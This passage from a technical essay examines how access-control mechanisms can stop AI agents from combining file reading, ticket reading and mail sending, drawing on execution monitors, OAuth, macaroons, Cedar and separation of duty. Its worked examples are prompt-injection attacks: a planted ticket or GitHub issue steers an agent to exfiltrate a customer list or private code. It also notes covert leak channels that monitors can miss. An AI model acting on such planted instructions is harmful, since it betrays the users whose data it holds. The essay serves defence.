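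The 33 cases out of 48 show that a stateless list fails on many sorts of task besides data theft, and that a check with access to the history need not block the harmless versions. They are not an estimate of how often real agents go wrong, because Zhu and Wang wrote the workflows to contain such faults, the 48 reduce to 25 distinct structures, and no language model took part. The check is also quick, with a median time of 84 microseconds to approve a change of plan on the computer they used.

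### A monitor with two states

An execution monitor watches one run of a program and can stop it before a forbidden step. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules such monitors can enforce. His first example is a rule that a program must not send any message after it has read a file, which is very close to the assistant's problem. Schneider describes the rule with a *security automaton*, a machine that is in one state at a time and may change state with each step of the program.

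```
 any step but FileRead          any step but Send
       +----+                        +----+
       |    |                        |    |
       v    |                        v    |
 --> [no file read] --FileRead--> [file read]
```

The automaton starts in the left state. Reading a file moves it to the right state, and no arrow leads back. The right state has no arrow for Send, so the monitor stops a program that tries to send a message after reading a file. Tracking which of the two states the automaton is in takes one bit of memory, which OAuth scopes and permission boundaries have nowhere to store.

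Schneider's rule allows a program to send first and read afterwards. A rule of "either, but not both" in any order needs a third state, for a program that has sent a message and may no longer read. The company's rule needs seven, one for each combination it permits:

| Used so far | Asks for `files.read` | Asks for `tickets.read` | Asks for `mail.send` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | → files | → tickets | → mail |
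| Files | stay | → files, tickets | → files, mail |
| Tickets | → files, tickets | stay | → tickets, mail |
| Mail | → files, mail | → tickets, mail | stay |
| Files, tickets | stay | stay | **refuse** |
| Files, mail | stay | **refuse** | stay |
| Tickets, mail | **refuse** | stay | stay |

The attack in the planted ticket now fails at its last step, because the monitor blocks the email after the assistant has read the ticket and then the customer list. Each of the three ordinary jobs still works in its own session. But if an employee has the assistant rank bug reports and then asks it to email a contract in the same session, the monitor blocks that email too, even if no ticket contained an attack.

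An automaton needs at least seven states to enforce this rule, because for any two of the seven, some series of later requests should be allowed from one but not from the other. If a rule bans only the use of all *n* capabilities together, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 states. That number grows quickly with *n*, but a monitor for Willison's rule needs to record only which of the three roles the context has covered, so seven states, or three bits, are enough even for a company with a thousand scopes.

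A rule aimed only at theft needs four states: nothing read, files read, tickets read, and both read. The monitor can ignore anything the assistant sends before it has read both. This version lets the assistant mail a customer in the morning and then rank bug reports, which the seven-state version forbids.

Ordinary access control is also a security automaton in Schneider's framework. Its state is a table of who holds which rights, and the table changes when someone with the authority adds or removes a right. The company could therefore enforce its rule with ordinary permissions by withdrawing `mail.send` as soon as the assistant has used the other two scopes, much like the one-way switch in Meta's example. The mail server would still check a list, but because using a right does not change the table, another program would have to track the session and update the list in time.

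Adding a token can only loosen the rules, but adding a second monitor to a run can only tighten them, because each step must then satisfy both monitors.

### What an execution monitor needs

Schneider proves that a monitor can enforce a rule only if three things hold. Whether a run breaks the rule must not depend on other runs. A violation must show up after a finite number of steps. And once a run has broken the rule, nothing it does later can repair the violation. Such rules are called safety properties. The company's rule is one, since a run breaks it when the assistant uses the third scope. Basin et al. (2012), who refine Schneider's account, place history-based access control in this class too. A rule about whether a secret influenced a message is not a safety property, because the influence can't be determined from a single run.

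A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor can prevent the next step. Schneider gives the counterexample of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because stopping a program doesn't stop time. It can prevent an agent's tool call if the call goes through the monitor. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's record. A record kept in the model's context window wouldn't meet this requirement, because injected instructions could lead the model to disregard it.

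The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor must recognise every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of Send must include all of them. The leaks described earlier went out through image addresses, domain-name lookups and the order in which a model opened links. A seven-state monitor that counted only `mail.send` as sending would have missed them all. The automaton is correct for the events it receives, and most of the practical work is deciding what those events should be.

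Schneider's monitor ends the run when it meets a violation, which is drastic for one bad tool call. Schneider notes that a monitor could instead tell the program about the violation and let it try something else, and that this option doesn't change which rules monitors can enforce. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, define monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, and these can enforce more rules. The company's rule doesn't need that extra power, but refusing only the mail would let the assistant finish ranking the bug reports.

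### How much history to keep

Zhu and Wang's checker keeps the whole sequence of actions and examines every order in which parallel parts of a plan could run. Six steps with no fixed order can run in 720 ways, and the checker gives no result if it would have to examine more than 4,096. Enforcing a combination rule requires much less than this. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember only which events have occurred, not their order or number. Fong calls this record a shallow history. When the program requests an event *a*, the monitor decides using only *a* and the set *H* of past events. If it allows the request, the record becomes *H* ∪ {*a*}.

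One policy that such a monitor can enforce is one-out-of-*k* authorization, which sorts programs into classes by what they do. In Fong's example, a browser may use the network and temporary files, an editor may use the user's files and temporary files, and a shell may start other programs. All three may also interact with the user. Nobody has to declare in advance which class a program belongs to. The monitor allows a request if everything the program has done so far, together with the new request, fits inside at least one class:

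*H* ∪ {*a*} ⊆ *C*ᵢ for some class *C*ᵢ.

Once a program has opened a network connection, it can no longer read the user's files. If the classes are the three pairs of the assistant's scopes, this policy lets the assistant use any two of the three scopes but not all three. Unlike the three separate tokens, it commits the assistant to one pair once the assistant has used two scopes. The same method works for any rule that forbids a list of combinations, because the monitor only has to test whether *H* ∪ {*a*} contains a forbidden combination.

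Fong proves that monitors can enforce some policies only if they keep more than a shallow history, which records which events have occurred but not their order. For example, a policy might permit only the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, and their prefixes. After *a* and *b* occur in either order, the shallow history is {*a*, *b*}. The monitor must then allow *c* because of the first sequence and *d* because of the second, so it also allows *abdc* and *bacd*, which the policy forbids.

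The lost order matters for agents when someone clears the context window. Suppose the assistant reads a ticket and a private file, then clears its context. Sending mail should now be safe. If it clears the context first and then reads the ticket and the file, sending mail is dangerous. A shallow history can't distinguish these cases because both contain the same three events. It also can't enforce a limit of three emails per session, because the record is the same after one email as after ten.

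Fong handles some of these cases with a monitor that can erase entries from its record. A forgetting rule specifies which entries to erase when a given event occurs. For the assistant, it would erase everything when the context is cleared. If the monitor erased its record earlier, the private text would still be in the context window but no longer on record. Even with forgetting, the monitor cannot enforce some rules, because different sequences of events can leave the same record. Two kinds of event can form eight sequences of length three, but the record can only be one of four sets, so some sequences must share one.

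Some systems discard the record of an action too early to enforce such a rule. Stack inspection, a security mechanism in Java, decides what a piece of code may do from the chain of function calls now in progress. When a function returns, it leaves the chain. Fong shows that stack inspection therefore cannot enforce "no *b* once *a* has occurred", while a shallow history can. Similarly, an agent's file-reading tool has finished by the time the agent sends mail, but the file's contents are still in the context window. A monitor that checked only the tools now running would not detect that the agent had read the file before sending mail.

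Other rules depend on both whether an earlier step happened and what it returned. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tools must include the tools for reading transactions and sending money, which lets the agent pay any amount to anyone. The paper's system requires the agent to read the transactions first, records the result, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount in that result. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else. The system then compiles the policy into an automaton whose states also store the recorded values.

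To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to carry out the attack. Their policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of allowed tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with these policies as without them.

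The remaining attacks show that a policy with memory can still permit too much. A vague request produces a broad policy, and some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, cannot be tested exactly. Tiffany and colleagues also note that a hijacked agent could leak information through the order of its permitted calls.

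## Can richer tokens or policy languages forbid a combination?

A plain list of permissions allows any combination of its entries, so it can't forbid a combination while allowing the parts. Newer tokens and policy languages can also express conditions such as amounts, recipients, times of day and a second service's approval, but most still check one request at a time. A few can enforce the software company's rule, and in each case a trusted program records what the agent has held or done.

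### Rich Authorization Requests

A scope string such as `mail.send` has no field for a recipient. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a client send structured objects instead of scope strings or alongside them. An object can name the type of access, the server, the actions and the kinds of data, along with details such as a payment of €123.50 to Merchant A. The authorization server asks the user to consent to these details, then enforces them together with the resource server.

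The standard's own example concerns a customer's contacts and photos. If one object lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", the client gets every pairing of an action with a data type. A client that wants less sends two objects, one for reading contacts and one for writing photos:

| Request | Contacts | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| One object with both actions and both data types | read, write | read, write |
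| Two objects | read | write |

With *A*ᵢ for the actions in object *i* and *D*ᵢ for its data types, the two objects together grant

(*A*₁ × *D*₁) ∪ (*A*₂ × *D*₂).

The second client can't change contacts, but it can read them and write to the photos, so it could copy a phone number into a photo's description. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the rights in such a token as "the union of the requested types of access". These fields can't express "read contacts or write photos, but not both", for the same reason that scopes can't.

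Finer permissions do prevent some thefts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) re-examines the GitHub attack. An agent holding an older type of GitHub token with the `repo` scope has about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work on every repository the user can access. Summarising the issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, and a token limited to reading that repository would have stopped the attack. Similarly, when an employee asks the assistant to send a customer a contract, the software company could issue a permission to email only that customer, and the mail server would refuse the stranger's address. Mail to a fixed, trusted recipient does not count as external communication in Willison's sense.

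This works when someone knows the details before the agent starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* that agents often discover the details along the way. An assistant planning a picnic doesn't know which park it will book, or the price, until it has searched. By then it has read several web pages, any of which could have influenced the recipient or amount it asks for.

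RFC 9396 also lets each service define its own object types and fields. A company could add a field that lists capabilities the client must not combine with the one being granted. To enforce this, the resource server would need to know whether the client had already used those capabilities, but the RFC provides no record of that.

### Refusing to issue a combination

An authorization server can enforce the rule when it issues tokens. OAuth already lets it refuse a request that its policy doesn't allow, so the company could configure it to issue any two of the assistant's scopes but never all three. An agent with a single token can use only that token's scopes, so if the token has at most two, every session is safe.

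The drawback is that someone must choose the pair in advance. An employee who wants bug reports ranked starts a session with `files.read` and `tickets.read`, and one who wants to mail a contract starts one with `files.read` and `mail.send`. If the assistant turns out to need a different pair, it has to start over in a new session. The seven-state monitor avoids this by letting the assistant settle on a pair as it works.

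An agent could also request its scopes one at a time, in separate tokens, so the server must record which scopes it has issued. If *H* is the set it has already issued in this context and *R* is the new request, the server should issue a token only when *H* ∪ *R* contains no forbidden combination. This is Fong's test on past events, with grants as the events, so an agent that obtains `files.read` has used one of its two allowed capabilities even if it never opens a file.

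The server must not remove a scope from *H* when the token expires. Suppose the agent gets a new token for each step and hands back the old one:

| Step | Scope in the token | In the context window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read new tickets | `tickets.read` | planted instruction |
| Open the customer list | `files.read` | planted instruction, customer list |
| Send mail | `mail.send` | planted instruction, customer list |

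The agent never holds more than one scope at a time, and each token is as narrow as possible. The theft still succeeds because revoking `files.read` doesn't remove the customer list from the context window.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a token issuer that can forbid combinations. Each permission carries up to three properties, which match those in Meta's Rule of Two. The issuer records the properties of every permission a session has held, including expired ones, and refuses any request that would give the session all three properties. Only the issuer can create a session, and it does so when the owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear its record by requesting a new session. Sub-agents inherit the record.

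The paper simulates an attack on a coding agent that reads public issues by default. One issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. At minute 92 the agent starts requesting access to private repositories, one per minute. At minute 96 it asks to open a pull request on a public repository, and the issuer refuses. By minute 125 its access to the private code has lapsed and it asks again, but the issuer still refuses because the session has held private code. Extra permissions also use up a limited budget, which held the agent to eight private repositories. The budget reduced the exposure, but only the rule on combinations prevented publication. The simulation was short, with parameters chosen for illustration, and the paper leaves building a prototype and testing it with real agents to future work.

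An agent's default permissions also count. Every session in this example starts with untrusted input, so no session can both read private code and publish anything. If the software company made `tickets.read` a default, its assistant could never mail a customer a contract. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. That job needs either the owner's approval for each use or a trusted step that cleans the material before passing it to a separate session.

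### Tokens from separate issuers

The guarantee depends most heavily on the assumption that every route by which the agent can act passes through the same issuer. Suppose the company keeps its tickets with one provider, its files with a second and its mail with a third, and each provider runs its own authorization server. A request to the mail provider for `mail.send` looks the same whether or not the client already holds tokens for the files and the tickets. The provider therefore can't grant it to a client with neither, as the company wants, without also granting it to a client with both. The other two providers are in the same position, so the client can collect all three scopes even though each provider follows its own policy correctly.

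In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville reports that Dmitri Zagidulin, who co-chairs a working group on AI agents at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this the "patchwork problem". An agent gets read access from one source and write access from another, then combines them in a way nobody authorised. This arrangement is normal in MCP. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one client may use several MCP servers, each with a different authorization server. Parkinson and colleagues add that tools may hold their own credentials, which no issuer would count.

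The providers could share their records, but they would need a way to tell which tokens belong to the same context. Deville points out that a service can't tell several agents apart when they work through one employee's account. Grouping tokens by account would therefore combine the permissions of unrelated agents, and providers would refuse harmless requests. Providers could group tokens by client instead, but they could then miss a combination, because an MCP host opens a separate client for each server.

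### Macaroons

One older design could in principle handle several issuers. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats. The issuing service must check all the caveats on every request. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats but cannot remove them.

A chain of signatures makes this possible. The service has a secret key *K* and computes the first signature from the token's identifier. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can forge without the key:

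σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*).

To add a caveat *c*₁, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one and throws the old one away:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁).

The service has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result. Someone who receives only σ₁ can add another caveat but can't recover σ₀ to remove the first.

*AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, points out that only the authorization server can narrow an OAuth token's scopes. With macaroons, the company's own software could hold broad tokens and give each session copies narrowed to one pair of capabilities. The company would still have to choose the pair in advance and keep the broad tokens away from the agent.

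An ordinary caveat tests something about the current request, such as the time, the operation or the network address. A *third-party caveat* requires a fresh proof from another service, called a discharge. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using these for logins, virus scans and checks for abuse. The software company could use them to enforce its rule:

1. The company sets up a monitor that keeps one record for each session.
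2. To each of the session's macaroons, for files, tickets and mail, it adds a caveat that requires a discharge from the monitor. It gives the agent only these copies.
3. Before each request, the agent asks the monitor for a discharge.
4. The monitor adds the capability to the session's record and issues the discharge, unless this would be the third of the three capabilities.
5. The agent sends the request with the discharge, and the service checks both.

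This works even if each of the three services issues its own macaroons, because the services need no information about one another and no relationship with the monitor. The monitor must count a capability when it issues the discharge. If it counted only when the agent used the discharge, the agent could get one for mail, read the ticket and the customer list, and then send the mail. The narrower rule against theft allows mail before the two reads, so it also needs discharges that expire almost immediately. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons to be efficient enough that each can be valid for only seconds.

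Birgisson and colleagues give time limits and restrictions on a request's arguments as ordinary uses of caveats, and a third-party service could keep the running total that a budget needs. *AIP* understates what caveats can do when it criticises them as too simple to express any of these limits. The larger obstacle is adoption, since all three services would have to accept macaroons and most online services use OAuth tokens. Even if they did accept them, the monitor would still decide whether to allow the combination, and the macaroon would only ensure that the services wait for that decision.

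### Token exchange and step-up consent

OAuth's token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another, often so that a second program can act on the user's behalf. The new token can record who is acting for whom. *Bounded Agents* notes that token exchange can't limit which permitted operations the second program combines, or make that program's permissions depend on what it has already done.

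With step-up consent, the authorization server asks the user to approve another scope when the agent needs it. A user who knew what the agent had read could apply the combination rule themselves. But the consent screen lists the requested scopes, and OAuth has no standard way to show the task behind them. In Chen and colleagues' example, on Monday, Alice asks for a picnic plan. On Tuesday afternoon she gets a request for permission to book a park and change her calendar, with no mention of the picnic. Similarly, a user asked to approve `mail.send` would not see that the assistant had opened the stranger's ticket an hour earlier.

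Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that a harmful request would arrive among many similar-looking harmless ones. It doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably legitimate. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to click "Approve" itself, and recommend a confirmation it can't fake, such as a fingerprint scan.

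### Conditions in cloud policies

AWS policies can contain conditions, which compare facts about a request with values the administrator set. For example, María's condition lets Zhang create a user only with her boundary attached. Other conditions test the time, the network address, whether the person logged in with a second factor, or a tag on the user or resource. Another checks which AWS services a request came through, much as Java's stack inspection checks which functions are running. But no condition checks which actions the same identity performed earlier.

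In AWS, a *session policy* caps the permissions of a temporary session, and a *service control policy* caps those of whole accounts. Like permission boundaries, neither can forbid a combination by itself. But a session policy can enforce a choice made in advance if a trusted launcher starts every assistant session with a policy that leaves out one of the three capabilities. The agent must not be able to start sessions itself, or it could open one for each pair of capabilities and hold all three.

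The launcher could instead record the history in a tag that marks a session as having read both tickets and files, and a policy could deny mail to any session with that tag. But a session keeps the tags it started with, so each change in the history requires a new session. The company must also cut off the old credentials, which AWS supports with a condition that rejects credentials issued before a certain time. This is clumsy for an agent that may change state several times a minute.

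### Cedar and the missing history

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS in which the rule takes two lines. Each Cedar request names who is asking, the action and the resource. It also includes a record of other facts, which Cedar happens to call the context:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendMail", resource)
when { context.hasReadFiles && context.hasReadTickets };
```

This is the version of the company's rule aimed at theft. In Cedar, a "forbid" overrides any "permit". Zhu and Wang's proof doesn't rule this version out, because it applies to a check that receives the same input after two different histories, and here the two added facts make the inputs different.

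The application that calls Cedar has to supply those facts, because Cedar evaluates each request afresh and stores nothing. That application then has to meet the requirements for an execution monitor. It must also update its record before it passes data to the agent. Otherwise, a request to send mail could arrive while the record still shows no reads.

Cedar also skips any policy that causes an error. If the application forgets to supply `hasReadFiles`, the rule above has no effect, and the mail goes out if another policy permits it. The company can prevent this by checking every request against a schema. The company can also put the test in the policy that permits mail, because Cedar refuses the request by default if it skips that policy.

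The same applies to other languages that test attributes. They can state a combination rule once a trusted party supplies the history as an attribute, but enforcement then depends mostly on that party to keep the history. Zhou and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. What a rule can express depends on the facts available to it, and checks on history can enforce a link between two calls only when the monitor observes both.

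### A token that carries the rule

*Bounded Agents* puts the combination rule into the agent's credentials. Each session has a signed record of the permitted resources, actions and kinds of data, together with a list *X* of pairs of actions that the session must not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the permitted sets intersect and the forbidden lists add up:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

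A sub-agent therefore can't drop a restriction it received from its parent. A gateway outside the model keeps the history and checks each new action against *X*.

Forbidding pairs of actions is too restrictive for the software company. A ban on reading files and then sending mail would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from mailing contracts. The system also accepts longer forbidden sequences, and two of them are enough to prevent the theft. Together they stop the assistant from sending mail after it has accessed both files and tickets, in either order.

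In tests, the gateway's protection depended heavily on its list of forbidden pairs. With a complete list, it blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, but 39.9% got through when one pair was missing. In a second collection, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded even though the list had the right pair. The test's labels classed two kinds of data-exporting tool as tools that only write, so the gateway didn't treat them as sending data out. An attack spread over two sessions also gets through, because the record covers only one session.

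### Harmless permissions that add up to administrator power

Cloud accounts have a related problem. One permission might let a developer create a small program that runs in the cloud, and another might let the developer assign an existing role to a program. Both are useful for everyday work. But if the account has an administrator role that such programs can take on, a developer with both permissions can write a program, give it that role, and have it do anything in the account. In Spera's terms, the two capabilities have unlocked a third, administrator access, which no policy granted the developer.

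Administrators can usually fix this by narrowing one of the two permissions, for example with a list of the roles that developers may assign. María's permission boundary puts a similar limit on the users Zhang creates. These remedies work because the extra power always comes through a particular role or a new user, which an administrator can limit. In the planted-ticket theft, the assistant gains no new permissions. It only moves information between resources it could already access, so there is no new identity to restrict.

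### MCP and the drafts for agents

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make scopes accumulate. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server where an agent needs one scope to connect, another to list the tools and a third to call one, plus a scope for the particular tool, such as `employees:read`. The agent's client adds each new scope to the ones it requested before. MCP makes the client responsible for this so that the client doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations.

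The accumulated request shows the authorization server the whole combination at once, so the server could refuse it. The specification doesn't require this check and doesn't define how authorization servers work. The check would also cover only one MCP server at a time, because the client must specify which server each token is for. If files, tickets and mail are on three servers, no single request lists all three scopes.

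The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has received several proposals for agents as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents, not standards, and expire after six months unless renewed. In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose a way to reduce the number of consent prompts. The agent works out all the scopes its plan requires and requests them together, once for each group of services that share an authorization server. If the software company's assistant planned all three of its jobs as one workflow, it would request exactly the combination the company wants to forbid.

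Jia and Peng recognise two risks. The agent keeps permissions after the step that needed them, and users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. For the first, they recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke it at the end. This limits what someone can do with a stolen token, but it relies on the agent to give up its permissions, and the data the agent has read stays in its context window. For the second, they suggest grouping the permissions on the consent screen by step. The list is then easier to read, but a dangerous combination could be harder to notice because each step may look reasonable by itself. An authorization server could check the full list for forbidden combinations before showing it to the user. Their draft doesn't propose this, and its published version lapsed in August 2026.

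Chen and colleagues' draft, from August 2026, comes closest to the problem. A user lets a travel assistant spend at most 100 units on a trip. The assistant has one agent book the flight and another book the hotel, using systems run by different organisations. Each agent's authorization may be valid, yet together they can spend more than 100. The draft identifies the missing piece as shared state. OAuth has no standard way for separate authorizations to refer to the same running total and enforce it. A combination rule across several issuers would need the same kind of shared record, although it would only have to hold three bits instead of a sum. The draft discusses spending limits, not combinations of capabilities, and sets out requirements without proposing a mechanism.

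## How did earlier systems forbid combinations of permissions?

Rules against combining permissions are much older than OAuth. The first ones dealt with dishonest employees, and security researchers later wrote similar rules for consultants, downloaded code, phone apps and AI agents. Some of these rules restrict which permissions a person or program *holds*, while others allow them to hold every permission but restrict which ones they *use*. The software company's assistant would have to give up a scope before it starts work under the first kind of rule, but only when it asks for the third scope under the second.

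### Separation of duty

A clerk who can both order goods and approve payments can order from a company that doesn't exist and then pay it. *Separation of duty* prevents this by requiring more than one person for a sensitive task. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, traces the idea in computer security to Roger Needham, who observed in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because a single accident or betrayal can't open it.

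In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson named separation of duty as one of two main defences against fraud and error in commercial computing. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, they argued, but it usually can't see whether the goods arrived. Their example is a purchase in four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
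3. Check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorise the payment.

Requiring four different people may be excessive. Li and colleagues suggest that the whole purchase should involve at least three people, and that the person who places an order must not authorise its payment.

A company can enforce this by keeping a history of each order. Any employee may then perform any step, but no one may perform more than one step on the same order. Nash and Poland described a rule of this kind in 1990. They took it from commercial practice and showed that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers could not implement it on their own.

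The other method needs no history. The company assigns permissions so that no one person, or group smaller than the required size, has all the permissions for the task. This is simpler, but it can fail when permissions change. Suppose Bob places an order, then loses the permission to order and gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues recommend cancelling open orders before revoking a permission, or keeping a history for those orders. The same problem occurs when a token issuer keeps no record of expired scopes.

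### Mutually exclusive roles

In *role-based access control*, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as Warehouse or Finance, and then assigns people to the roles. The usual way to separate duties in such a system is to declare some roles mutually exclusive. In the general form, the administrator chooses a set of roles *R* and a number *t*, and no user *u* may belong to *t* or more of them:

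|roles(*u*) ∩ *R*| < *t*.

With one role for each of the assistant's scopes and *t* = 3, this constraint is the same as the software company's rule, which permits seven combinations and rejects the eighth. This is consistent with the proof that no grant can express the rule, because the constraint limits which grants an administrator may make, and an assistant still receives only one of them.

Products may support only part of the general form. The manual for Sybase's database describes exclusion between two roles, such as one for requesting payments and one for approving them. If the company could exclude only pairs, it would have to forbid a pair it wants to allow. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties* describes midPoint, a current identity-management product that can refuse a conflicting role or, for example, require an extra approval.

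Li and colleagues worked out which requirements role exclusion can enforce exactly, so that it blocks every unsafe assignment of roles and no safe one. Suppose a task needs *n* roles and the company wants at least *k* people to take part. If every role has at least one member, there are three cases:

| People required | Exact constraint |
|---|---|
| *k* = 2 | Nobody may hold all *n* roles |
| 2 < *k* < *n* | None exists |
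| *k* = *n* | Nobody may hold two of the roles |

A purchase with four roles and a minimum of three people falls in the middle row. One employee can safely hold Warehouse and Accounting if two others hold Engineering and Finance. Another can hold Engineering and Finance if two others hold the remaining roles. But if both arrangements exist at once, two people can complete the purchase. A role constraint applies to one person at a time, so it can't allow each arrangement without also allowing both together, and the administrator has to choose a constraint that forbids some harmless assignments.

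The company's rule is in the first row, since it only requires that no single assistant hold all three scopes.

A program can quickly check that users comply with a set of exclusions just by counting each user's roles, but checking that the exclusions prevent the fraud can be much harder. Li and colleagues prove that this second problem is coNP-complete even when every exclusion covers just two roles and the goal is only to keep one person from holding every permission. The problem is hard because several roles can include the same permission, so a dishonest employee may have several possible roles for each step. Each of those roles rules out some roles for other steps, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

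This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an administrator needs to repeat the check only when the roles change, not each time someone joins one. A bank that the paper cites had about 40,000 users but only 1,300 roles. The problem also translates into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. When the goal is only to prevent any single user from holding every permission in a forbidden set, the system can quickly compare each user's permissions with that set.

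The difficulty remains in newer access-control models. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan and Ray (2025) prove that safety analysis in next-generation access control is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm runs much faster than brute-force search under realistic conditions, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes bring it close to its worst case.

The exclusions so far are *static*, meaning they limit which roles a user may belong to. A *dynamic* exclusion lets a user belong to both roles but not activate both at once in a session. In Sybase's example, a senior auditor may also be an equipment buyer, but may not act as both at the same time.

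Li and colleagues argue that dynamic exclusion doesn't really separate duties, because an employee can place an order in one session, log out, and authorise the payment for it in the next. The separation works better for an assistant that starts each session with an empty context window, provided that no memory or shared files carry data between sessions. Even then, the assistant must not be able to swap roles during a session, for the same reason that it must not swap one token for another.

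### The Chinese Wall

A consultant who has seen one bank's confidential plans shouldn't advise its rival. Rules of this kind had legal force for financial firms in Britain when David Brewer and Michael Nash turned them into an access-control policy in 1989. They named it the Chinese Wall, after the financial industry's term for a barrier between departments.

The policy groups files by company and groups competing companies into *conflict-of-interest classes*. As *The Chinese Wall Policy* sets it out, a consultant may read a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already read, or to a class from which they have read nothing. If *H* is the set of files already read, the consultant may read file *o* only if every file *h* in *H* satisfies

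company(*o*) = company(*h*) or class(*o*) ≠ class(*h*).

Under the stricter rule for writing, the consultant may write to a company's files only if the read rule allows access to them and the consultant cannot read unsanitised information about any other company. Sanitised information is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. The usual interpretation counts only files the consultant has already read, not every file they might be able to read later.

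Suppose a consultant, Nadia, works at a firm that advises Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The two banks are in one class and the oil company is in another. None of the files are sanitised.

| Nadia's request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Bank A's accounts | Allow | She has read nothing yet |
| Write a report in Bank A's files | Allow | She has read only Bank A's data |
| Read Bank B's accounts | Refuse | Bank B competes with Bank A |
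| Read the oil company's plans | Allow | The oil company is in another class |
| Write a report in the oil company's files | Refuse | She has read Bank A's data |
| Write another report in Bank A's files | Refuse | She has read the oil company's data |

Nadia was free to choose Bank B instead of Bank A, and the system would then have refused her Bank A's files. Her colleague Omar, who started with the same permissions, might choose Bank B. What each of them can read depends on what they have already read, so an administrator can't work out their current access from a list of permissions alone.

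Omar's case also shows why the write rule is needed. He has read the files of Bank B and the oil company, and the read rule bars him from Bank A's files. But if Nadia could copy a figure from Bank A's accounts into the oil company's files, Omar could read it there. The write rule prevents this, but it also stops Nadia from writing an ordinary report for either client.

Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that the original model lets people write only early on and to very little data. Kessler's version lets conflicts of interest change as information moves, and adds walls to block indirect flows. In the example, Nadia might be able to write to the oil company's files, but those files would then conflict with Bank B's.

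The software company can't use the Chinese Wall as it stands, because a conflict class forbids every pair of its members, and the company wants to allow every pair and forbid only all three together. If it put files, tickets and mail in one conflict class, the assistant could use only one of them. If it put them in separate classes, the read rule would allow all three. The write rule could stop the theft if the company treated an outgoing email as a write to someone else's files. But the rule would then also stop the assistant from opening a contract and mailing it to the customer.

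### Downloaded programs with a history

By the late 1990s, web browsers were downloading small Java programs and running them on the user's computer, so the browser had to decide what a stranger's program could do. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) proposed basing that decision on what the program had done so far, as well as on who wrote it and where it came from. Their system for Java, Deeds, kept a selective record of each program's requests and used it to decide whether to allow the next one.

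One example policy lets a program read local files or open a network connection, but not both. A game that downloads new levels can use the network, and an image viewer can open the user's photos. The program's first request settles which of the two it may do:

| First request | Later file request | Later network request |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Allow | Refuse |
| Open a connection | Refuse | Allow |

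This policy is close to Schneider's rule that a program must not send after reading a file, but it applies in either order. Edjlali and colleagues hoped that such policies would let people run more programs without giving up security or convenience. The browser, editor and shell classes that Fong later analysed come from the same work. The policy's weakness is that many useful programs need both permissions. A mail program reads a file and then sends it as an attachment, so a user would have to exempt the program or do without attachments.

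In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) tracked which code had run instead of which operations it had requested. They were trying to fix a weakness in stack inspection, which considers only the functions still in progress.

Suppose a trusted program gets the name of a temporary file from a downloaded plug-in and then deletes that file. A malicious plug-in returns the name of the password file instead. By the time the program tries to delete it, the plug-in has finished and left the stack, so stack inspection finds only trusted code there and permits the deletion.

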